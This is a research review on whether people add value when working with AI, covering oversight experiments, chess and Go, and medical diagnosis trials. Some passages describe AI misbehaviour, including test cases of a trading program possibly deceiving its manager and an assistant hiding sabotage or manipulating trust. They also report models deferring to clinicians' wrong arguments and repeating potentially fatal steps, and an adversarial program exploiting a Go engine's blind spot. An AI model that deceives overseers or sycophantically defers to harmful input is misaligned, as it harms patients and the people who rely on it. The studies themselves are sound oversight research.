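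Here the two sides were almost equally good and an oracle would have gained more than 12 points, but none of the methods came close to that. The 12.7 per cent is not an estimate of how often people could correct an AI in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent and rejected several that the AI already did too well. Many of the questions also had only two possible answers, so some of the opportunity must be luck, as with the coin that replaced the insurance assessor.

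### Where people and models went wrong

As the error correlations given earlier showed, Sonnet's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall. Shi and colleagues did not establish why, but their record of disagreements gives a good idea. The two models tended to lean the same way, and people did not lean with them:

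- Both models were too suspicious of a trading program's honest reports. Sonnet called 31 of them deceptive that the committees correctly cleared, and the committees made the opposite mistake twice. Against Gemini the count was 21 to 3.
- Both models were too willing to let a robot carry out dangerous household tasks. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the committees refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the committees accepted. Against Gemini the count was 20 to 8.
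- On questions about customs in different countries, both models often marked several answers as true when only one was. When Sonnet did this, the committees won 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet 23. Against Gemini they won 187 and lost 37.

One plausible explanation is that developers train different models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models pick up the same habits, whereas people learned what is dangerous in a kitchen by cooking. Nobody has tested this here. If it is right, a second model will often be a poor check on the first, even when it is the more accurate of the two.

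Some of these human advantages may not last. Of the questions about customs, 93 per cent had exactly one true answer, so a model that expected only one might avoid many of the errors that people corrected. When Sonnet marked a single answer, it won 133 disagreements and lost 20.

Xu and colleagues found that people did well on questions that a single web search could answer, and noticed when an assistant was manipulating somebody's trust to get personal information. The model was better at questions that required linking several facts, and at spotting sabotage hidden in routine work such as processing invoices.

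### Why help from the AI led people to correct fewer of its errors

An obvious way to combine a person and an AI is to let the AI help the person, and Shi and colleagues tried this in two forms. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

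Working unassisted, the committees were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, they were right on only 20.6 per cent of them. With Gemini's smaller questions, their score on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. They did better on the questions that the AI got right, by 7 points with Sonnet and 12 with Gemini. Their overall score therefore changed little, from 62.5 per cent unassisted to 61.7 with Sonnet and 64.5 with Gemini. The share of all questions that the committees got right and the AI got wrong fell from about 13 per cent to 7 or 8.

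The likely cause is over-reliance, which means accepting AI answers that the person could have recognised as wrong. In one case, a trading program bought shares after several insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. People were asked whether this report was deceptive. The official answer was no, because the program had disclosed the tips, and all three people who answered without help also said no. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers, with an argument that the program was trying to obscure its real reasons. All three people who saw the suggestions said the report was deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unassisted group. They seem to have had doubts and gone along with the AI anyway.

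Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about deception, and 16 per cent on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. Nobody had told them which suggestion was Sonnet's top answer, so they were presumably responding to Sonnet's reasons.

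Splitting up the question left people little to do. On the questions about customs, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers, and in most sessions it left none blank. People were reviewing its work rather than contributing their own. On a puzzle about a Danish film director, Gemini's own final answer was correct, but the three people saw only its intermediate steps. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

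These results have two limitations. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and could not show that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. The assistants also could not search the web, though the models could when they answered the factual questions on their own. Sonnet's suggestions lowered the committees' score by 26 points on one set of those questions, but the lack of web search may explain that drop better than over-reliance does.

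Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. They showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it had little confidence. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the help had no clear effect on how well they caught its errors. Dividing the question into smaller ones failed completely on the transcripts of possible deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

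### Why routing missed the opportunity

Routing avoids over-reliance by having the person and the AI answer separately. A rule then decides whose answer to use in each case. Shi and colleagues tested several such rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the joint system averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

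Some combinations did better than this. On all 3,163 test questions, taking the answer from either Sonnet or the unassisted committee, whichever was more confident, scored 67.9 per cent, compared with 67.0 for Sonnet alone. This is a real gain, but always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 79.1.

Most of the rules relied on the AI's confidence, which is only a rough guide to its errors. If one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were chosen at random, the right one would have the higher stated confidence about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on the transcripts of possible deception, so it gave the rule no useful information on those questions.

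A better measure of confidence would still not be enough. Asking a person helps only when the AI is wrong *and* the person is right, and the questions an AI is unsure about are often hard for people too. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to the questions about customs, the committees won 33 of the disagreements and lost 17. When it gave inconsistent answers to a set of reasoning puzzles, they won 11 and lost 17. Sending every doubtful case to a person would therefore improve results on the customs questions but worsen them on the puzzles.

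The AI was also confident in some of the cases where people would have helped most. On the dangerous household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the committees got right. The rule broke ties in the AI's favour, so it kept Sonnet's wrong answer in all 39 cases, however confident the committees were.

Because the signals were so weak, some rules didn't use people's answers. One that learned from past results chose Gemini's answer every time and missed all 418 available corrections. Always choosing Gemini, which was slightly better, is a sensible policy if nothing reliably shows when to ask the person.

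The researchers also tried routing questions by subject matter. They gave a language model descriptions of the strengths people had shown in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and had it choose who should answer each question. On average this did about as well as the AI alone. The model couldn't apply the descriptions consistently. When the researchers added a few worked examples to its instructions, its choice changed for 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It labeled the same puzzles "mechanical execution" when it assigned them to people and "formal reasoning" when it assigned them to the AI.

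### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made routing work on a narrower task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they used the share of judgments that agreed as its confidence. The checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the majority vote of about five people was right on 80.6 per cent.

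But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Handing those sentences to people corrected about 30 more answers than it spoiled and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. This worked because the checker's confidence followed its accuracy fairly closely, and because people did better than the checker on the sentences where its confidence was low.

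The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the checker's output for those 280 sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted people when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected scored 79.3 per cent when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3 for unassisted people. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent, which was not reliably different from the 61.5 for unassisted people. An AI can reach the wrong conclusion from good sources, and people who see only the sources can still reach the right one.

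Showing people less does not always help, since search results without the selected quotations had no clear effect. Showing them two opposing arguments from the AI also had no clear effect, possibly because there was so much to read.

When people saw the quotations, their majority-vote score on the doubtful sentences rose to 84.5 per cent, and the joint system's score reached 91.3 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals scored 82.7 per cent on the full set without assistance, up from 75.1 per cent at the start, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered their scores. The joint system scored 90.3 per cent, which was still better than the AI alone.

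Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off between doubtful and safe sentences using the same data on which they report the result, which may make the result look better than it is. The three recent studies are not independent, because Rishub Jain helped lead all of them. Still, the study by Jain and colleagues shows that a joint system can beat an AI that is clearly better than the people working with it. Shi and colleagues recommend trying the same approach on their harder questions, especially those on which the AI is confident and wrong.

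### Unused opportunity and no opportunity

A joint system may fail to beat the AI alone because the person had no right answers that the AI lacked, or because the person had some and the system did not use them. The pooled results from 2020 to mid-2023 do not show which explanation is right, because they record average scores and not who was right on each case.

The recent tests mostly missed the possible gain. The best method that Xu and colleagues tried gained 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9, and the simple confidence rule that Shi and colleagues tested gained 0.9 out of about 12. The missing answers were already in the data, so better routing or a better way of presenting the AI's work might recover some of them, though probably not all, since some were lucky guesses.

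People could add almost nothing on the factual questions, because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3 per cent of them correctly and even a perfect partner could have added only 1.7 points. On 11 very hard academic questions about which the model was unsure, both the model and the majority vote of the unassisted participants were wrong every time. A rule that routes each question to either the model or the people could not help there, because both answers were wrong. When people and the model worked together, 2 of the 11 answers were right with either form of assistance, though so few could be luck. The participants were not specialists, so different people might also help.

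Assistance can also turn the first situation into the second. For the trading program, Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a routing rule would have passed the question to people. Unassisted people would have answered correctly, but people who had read Sonnet's suggestions would have given its wrong answer.

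## What happens to the human contribution when AI becomes much stronger?

The experiments described so far each tested one AI at one point in time, and people added more where they were better at the task than the AI. Chess has the longest record of how the human contribution changes as machines become much stronger than people. People have played competitively in partnership with programs since 1998, the year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

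### Centaurs

Kasparov promoted the idea of people playing chess with a computer's help. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov tied a six-game match 3–3 in which each could consult a computer. Chess players came to call such a partnership a centaur. Between 2005 and 2008, there were eight online "freestyle" tournaments that anyone could enter with any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first, although many had expected grandmasters with computers to win. Their strength was in handling chess software.

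According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov came to think that the future of chess might be about which combination of people, machines and interfaces plays best. He also noticed that the person's job was changing. At first, the person supplied the strategy and the program supplied the tactics. As programs improved, the person moved towards "quality control", checking that the program's moves fitted the plan. In 2017, he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines.

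The amateurs' win is good evidence that a centaur did not need a grandmaster, but it is harder to say whether it needed a person at all. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently finished first in these tournaments, although programs could enter alone and were already better than any human player. But the second tournament went to the entry of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, so "consistently" may be too strong.

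In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan graded moves instead of counting wins. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a program released in 2013, five years after the last of the tournaments. Freestyle teams chose the move Stockfish ranked first more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But they did slightly worse than the computers on the average value lost per move by Stockfish's evaluation, both in raw terms and when scaled to allow for lopsided positions. Since the teams agreed with Stockfish more often but lost about as much per move, they must have lost more on average when they disagreed with it.

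The programs with the best error scores all played in one series of long matches, where they had two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move, so thinking time may explain part of the result. Stockfish, which was used to measure the errors, also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so its scores would have been too low for a team that analysed more deeply than it did. Regan replies that quick analysis can still measure the general quality of play. His figures suggest that people added a little in 2005–2008. In 2017, a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

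### Days to think about a move

Correspondence chess should suit a human partner better. Players have 50 days for every ten moves, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, described in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) what he had been able to add.

In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the programs of the time recommended that Edwards castle, which would have left him a pawn ahead. He saw that his opponent could then block the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached an ending that he could win. The programs could not search far enough ahead to detect the difference. In 2017 he surprised Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a move that seems at first glance to lose a piece. Edwards calls it "human inspired and computer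 confirmed".

Then programs that judge positions with neural networks, such as Leela and Stockfish 16, became generally available. Edwards ran his old games through them and found serious errors in almost all of the games. He won the world title with only two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

The game he worked hardest on ended in a draw. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent, Sergey Osipov, into advancing a pawn by one square. His plan then needed another advance, but forcing it would have taken more than 50 moves, and a player may claim a draw when 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game. He called his manoeuvre one "that no computer would consider or find", in comments quoted on a chess forum in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. The person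 who posted the comments wondered how programs would assess the manoeuvre in five years.

Edwards thinks slow manoeuvring of this kind may be the main hope left for people. He wrote in *American Chess Magazine* that when a program rates several moves almost equally, a player would be "daft" to take its top choice automatically and does better to study how grandmasters handled similar positions (Edwards, 2023). His early examples are convincing cases of a person correcting a program, but they don't show how often he overruled a program and was wrong, which we would need to know to judge his overall contribution.

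### Almost every game is now a draw

| World final | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 110 of 135 finished games drawn |
| 27th | 2011 | 120 of 136 drawn |
| 32nd | 2020 | 119 of 136 drawn |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 of 136 drawn |
| 34th | 2024 | Every finished game drawn by August 2026, with 54 per cent finished |

The first two figures come from *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015), an open letter in which the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel warned the ICCF about draws. The figures for the 32nd final come from a forum tally, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, and understate the trend because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a reader on the US Chess forum checked a couple of that player's losses and found the final positions even, so he probably did not lose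 them because of his position.

The last two rows come from the federation's own reports. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the 33rd final had only ten wins, all after the sudden death of one of the players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten players shared the title. A year later, Tani (2026) reported that the finished games of the 34th final were "unfortunately all in draws". The federation's tables show that the winner won six of 16 games in the 24th final (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*) and three games in the 29th (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*).

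Draws are just as common among lower-rated players. Nearly all of the 78 games were draws in ICCF's *WS/MN/B/34*, a 2021 event for players rated around 2300. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the share of draws at about 98 per cent in many tournaments.

The draw rate alone can't show that the human players no longer matter. Chess may simply be a draw when both sides play well. If so, two excellent partnerships will draw whether the people in them contribute a great deal or nothing. Both sides in these games also include a person, so the results compare one human–AI team with another and never with the AI alone. A proper test would enter some programs without people, on the same hardware and with the same number of days to think. Such tests are scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 recent lines of chess research and found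 human–AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

But if good play leads to a draw, a person can no longer win points against a sound opponent, however deeply they understand the game. Similarly, people could add almost nothing on the factual questions that GPT-5-mini nearly always got right.

Starting from uneven positions could separate the two explanations. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, already does this to avoid draws. In September 2025, a trial listed as ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* brought the Championship's openings to correspondence players. One of the players, Harvey Williamson, predicted in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* that 99 per cent of the games would not be draws. Fewer draws would still not prove that people matter, because if White wins every game from an opening that favours White, the players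 remain level. Better evidence would be some players winning consistently, provided that faster computers did not explain their wins.

### Go

In Go, programs overtook people much faster. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, won a game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 when the program badly misjudged a position. A year later its successor beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, without losing a game.

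Yet Go programs that beat every professional had blind spots. In 2022 researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, a leading Go program, and it learned to win by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudged as safe. A strong amateur copied the method and won nearly all his games. By 2024, retraining had blocked the known attack, but newly trained attackers could still win. A human partner who knew about this weakness could therefore have corrected a far stronger program, though such positions seldom arise unless an opponent aims for them.

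### Three periods, and the person as a liability

Some AI safety researchers divide the history of a field into three periods. In the human period, people are better than AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI together do better than either alone. In the AI period, AI is better than people, and adding a person makes no real difference. A field might skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period, and fields will move between periods at different times.

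To find the boundary between the last two periods, one can again compare a person with the computing the same money would buy. If a chess team would do better to spend its whole budget on computing, chess is in the AI period, even if an unpaid person could occasionally help.

In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the person becomes worse than superfluous, "a net liability". He estimated that the era of centaurs, or human–computer teams, lasted barely a decade in chess and would have been shorter if anyone had been seriously researching computer chess. In Go he gave it "a year at best". He said it was irresponsible of Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen to offer centaurs as a comforting model for the future of work.

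His dates fit freestyle chess, where players had an hour or so. They fit correspondence chess less well, since in 2017, nearly two decades after León, Edwards was still finding moves that programs missed. One reader objected that nobody can generalize from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalized from chess when they liked the lesson. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection.

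### Why the right to agree is not enough

A person who can always play the program's move seems unable to do worse than the program. She could match its score by agreeing with it every time, and any good idea of her own would raise that score.

To collect the bonus, she needs a good way of telling when to disagree, which the insurance assessor lacked. This is even harder when the program is much stronger. Suppose she and the program disagree 1,000 times and she is right once. If she feels equally sure about nine of the other cases and overrules the program in all ten, she corrects one error and introduces nine. She can avoid this by never overruling it, but then she contributes nothing to the moves and still has to be paid. She may also slow the program down.

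Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the problem with two chess programs. Maia imitates human players, in this case strong amateurs, and Leela learned only by playing against itself. When the programs chose different moves, a "manager" picked one of them. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half.

In a team of two evenly matched chess programs, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against the opposing program and Leela alone averaged 0.35. The team averaged about 0.50 when a strong chess program managed it, and 0.54 when the manager was a network trained only to predict which partner to trust in each position. An oracle manager reached 0.80. The network had not been taught the rules of chess, so knowing the partners' strengths helped more than knowing the game. This may also be why two amateurs could win a freestyle tournament.

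The researchers then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. When the gap in strength was smallest, both managers still did better than Leela alone. In the more unequal teams neither did, although the oracle still did considerably better. The oracle rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that a few decisions mattered greatly and that the managers could not recognize them.

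Some of those gains may be impossible to achieve in practice, because the oracle could play out the game against a copy of the actual opponent. Maia also can't stand in for a correspondence champion who has weeks to think. But the simulation does show how a much weaker partner can have something valuable to offer without helping the team.

### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

Besides misjudging when to overrule an AI, people can read too much into its agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts the person already used. For example, an estate agent values a house low because the survey found damp. The AI has read the same survey and also gives a low value. She takes this as confirmation and lowers her figure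 again, counting the damp twice.

In the model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown number, such as a price, from a set of small clues. The ability of each is the amount of information in the clues it has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has too. She knows how reliable each estimate is, but she wrongly assumes that no clues are shared. Write *h* for her ability, *a* for the AI's and *p* for what was known beforehand. The average squared errors are:

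- person alone: 1 ÷ (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (p + a)
- person using the AI: 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = p + h + a

The term with λ is the penalty for overlap. Help begins when the third error falls below the first, which happens once the AI's ability passes (p + h)(2λ − 1). If less than half of the AI's information is old news to her, this number is negative and even a weak AI helps. Replacement becomes the better choice when the AI's own error is the lowest of the three. With *p* and *h* both set to 1, as in the paper's charts, the formulas give these thresholds:

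| Overlap | AI ability at which help begins | AI ability above which replacement is better |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any | 2.56 |
| 50% | any | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | never the best choice | 1.00 |

The more information the person and the AI have in common, the narrower the range of relative ability in which combining them helps, and it narrows from both ends. At 25 per cent overlap, the AI must have over two and a half times the person's ability before it does better without her. At 75 per cent, combining them never helps, and the best choice is whichever of the two is better alone.

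Replacing the person with the AI works better because she doesn't allow properly for the overlap, not because she has nothing to add. With an overlap of 60 per cent and an AI of ability 1.5, the AI alone has an error of 0.400, while the person using it has an error of 0.433. If she allowed properly for the overlap, her error would be 0.397, slightly lower than the AI's. In the model, a person who does this always adds something as long as she has a clue that the AI lacks, but she adds very little when the AI is this strong.

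Amin and colleagues conclude that replacing people eventually becomes the better option if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from old. Trusting the AI slightly too little can also help because it offsets the double counting, according to WebWire's press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (30 November 2026).

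All this is theoretical, and the researchers leave it to later studies to measure the overlap in real work. They expect the overlap to stay about the same when AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. A new kind of source, such as a camera, could increase the overlap.

### Where chess is a poor guide

A chess program can practise on exactly the game it will play because the rules never change, whereas a tax adviser has to deal with rules that change every year and clients who keep finding new ways to arrange their affairs.

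The rules of chess also define what counts as a good result, so the game cannot test whether people are central in the sense of choosing the aims. People can also want to play without being useful. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary stage of the correspondence world championship rose from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026, even as the finals produced more and more draws.

Most importantly, both partners in chess see the whole board, so Edwards could help only by making better use of information the program also had. Elsewhere, the person may know something the AI does not, and this can matter even if the AI is far better at reasoning. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has given an opinion and it is positive, the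 chance of disease is about 6.5 per cent, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83 per cent, but only if they rely on separate evidence. If they have looked at the same scan, the second positive opinion may add almost nothing.

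## What do doctors and patients add to medical AI?

A doctor can notice or ask about things that nobody has entered into a computer, whereas a chess program sees everything the player sees. Medicine is therefore a good place to study how much people add through private information, meaning information that a person has or can get and the AI has not received. Patients have even more of it than doctors, such as where it hurts and whether they have been taking their tablets.

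### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of private information in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, so the doctor should override the formula.

Meehl did not mean this as a general defence of clinical judgment. In the same book he reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. A few years later he wrote that a clinician who disagrees with the formula should trust his own judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

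For example, suppose the formula predicts whether the professor will go to the cinema on 1,000 evenings and is right on 900. On 5 evenings he has a broken leg, so the doctor overrules the formula and the score rises to 905. She then also overrules it on 95 evenings because of hunches, such as that he looked tired or the film had poor reviews. The formula is right on 80 per cent of those evenings, so she corrects 19 errors but spoils 76 correct predictions, and the score falls to 848. Her hunches had some basis, since the formula is less reliable on those evenings, but they were far too weak to justify overruling it. A broken leg does justify it, because she can be sure of the injury and it rules out the trip.

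Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, but a language model can take in such a fact. Suppose an AI reads that a patient's blood pressure has stayed high on a drug and recommends doubling the dose. The patient has told her doctor that she stopped taking the drug weeks ago because it made her dizzy. The doctor can add this in one sentence and ask again instead of overruling the AI. The doctor and patient still contributed the fact, but the AI may use it better than the doctor would.

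### When everybody reads the same case

In most trials, the doctor and the AI read the same written summary of a patient, so the doctor has no information about the patient that the AI lacks. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six of these summaries. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

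That result is now dated, and the comparison slightly favored the AI, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had to work out for themselves how to use it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases to test whether a better way of working together would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, then compare its view with the clinician's and point out where the two disagreed. The 27 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 per cent, and the 43 who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing it, compared with 75 per cent without AI.

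The 75 per cent is what the 43 clinicians scored before they saw the AI's analysis, not the score of a separate group, so part of their 7-point gain may come from taking a second look. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which is not statistically different from either group, but that average comes from only 30 responses, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points. The AI seems to have helped mainly by preventing very poor answers. After seeing its analysis, the clinicians who answered first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worse in 12.

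Two other tests compared doctors with and without AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The paper's figures imply that the AI was right on 87.5 per cent (168 of 192) of the questions for which three physicians had rated its sources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians, most of them not rheumatologists, diagnosed three difficult rheumatic cases. The AI they used has a European certificate for medical use, but it was no better at these cases than they were. With the AI, they took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206, and their confidence averaged 57 per cent, though only a third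 of their diagnoses were right.

| Score, per cent | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71 | 83 | about 87 |
| Rheumatology trial (MedPage Today) | 35 | 33 | 33 |

The tests scored answers differently, so the numbers are comparable only within each row. None of the four shows synergy. This is weaker evidence against doctors than it seems, because they could add only a different reading of the same text. Questioning the patient, examining her and choosing medical tests were, as Everett and colleagues put it, "assumed, not assessed".

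### When the doctor tells the AI what she thinks

Doctors can also contribute by giving the AI their own opinion. Lam and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. AI models put the correct diagnosis first more often when they were given pooled lists of possible diagnoses from several resident physicians. A single physician's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

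Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the same idea on a larger scale, using simulated clinician input, 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Adding an expert's list of diagnoses raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. A misleading list, which left out the correct diagnosis, lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost about 30 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

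The misleading input also proposed next steps that could harm the patient, some of which expert raters judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26 per cent.

Real clinicians have the same effect on an AI. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the clinician's in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when the AI answered first and in 48 per cent when it had already seen the clinician's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A doctor who explains what she thinks before asking for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. If she takes the agreement as confirmation, she is counting her own opinion twice, which is correlation neglect.

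Lopez and colleagues tested whether models accept good arguments and reject bad ones by having a simulated clinician argue with them. When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 were much better at rejecting wrong arguments, accepting only 6 or 7 per cent of them, but they also accepted only about 27 per cent of the correct ones. These arguments were all about a case the model had already read, however. A new fact, such as the unswallowed tablets, might change a model's diagnosis when an argument does not.

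When the clinician began her input by saying she was not confident in her reasoning, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists, and they kept the benefit of expert lists. It still seems wise to give an AI the facts first and let it answer before offering one's own opinion.

### When the AI is wrong

Doctors are usually asked to check an AI so that they can catch its mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors do catch them. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases with AI advice available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

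In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case. The physicians therefore had the information they needed to catch the error. Overall, physicians who got the flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent and the others 84.9 per cent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports a loss of 14 to 18 points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the plain averages differ by 11.6.

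Half of this AI's advice was wrong, which makes it much worse than any AI a hospital would buy. The trial therefore shows how good trained physicians are at catching errors, but it provides little evidence about whether AI harms their performance on balance. An earlier American study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had a similar result. Bihorac reports that the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on did little to help.

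Citations can make checking harder. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues examined cases in which a physician started with the right answer and the AI then offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The physicians still corrected far more errors than they introduced, 110 against 23. But in the fact-checking study described earlier, Jain and colleagues got better results by showing people the quotations without the AI's verdict, which looks promising to try with doctors.

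### Auditing for shared errors

A hospital that wants doctors and AI to check each other needs to know whether they misdiagnose the same patients. Amoei and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that every hospital measure this on its own cases before adopting a model. Doctors record a diagnosis without AI, the model works from the same information, and reviewers compare both with the established answer. The hospital then counts the cases in which only the doctor, only the model, or both were wrong. It repeats the exercise with doctors using the model, because the doctors' and the model's errors may no longer be independent once one has seen the other's answer.

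In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, only the doctor is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The doctor therefore errs in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). The actual number is about twice that. Amoei and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, so the hospital in the example would reject the model.

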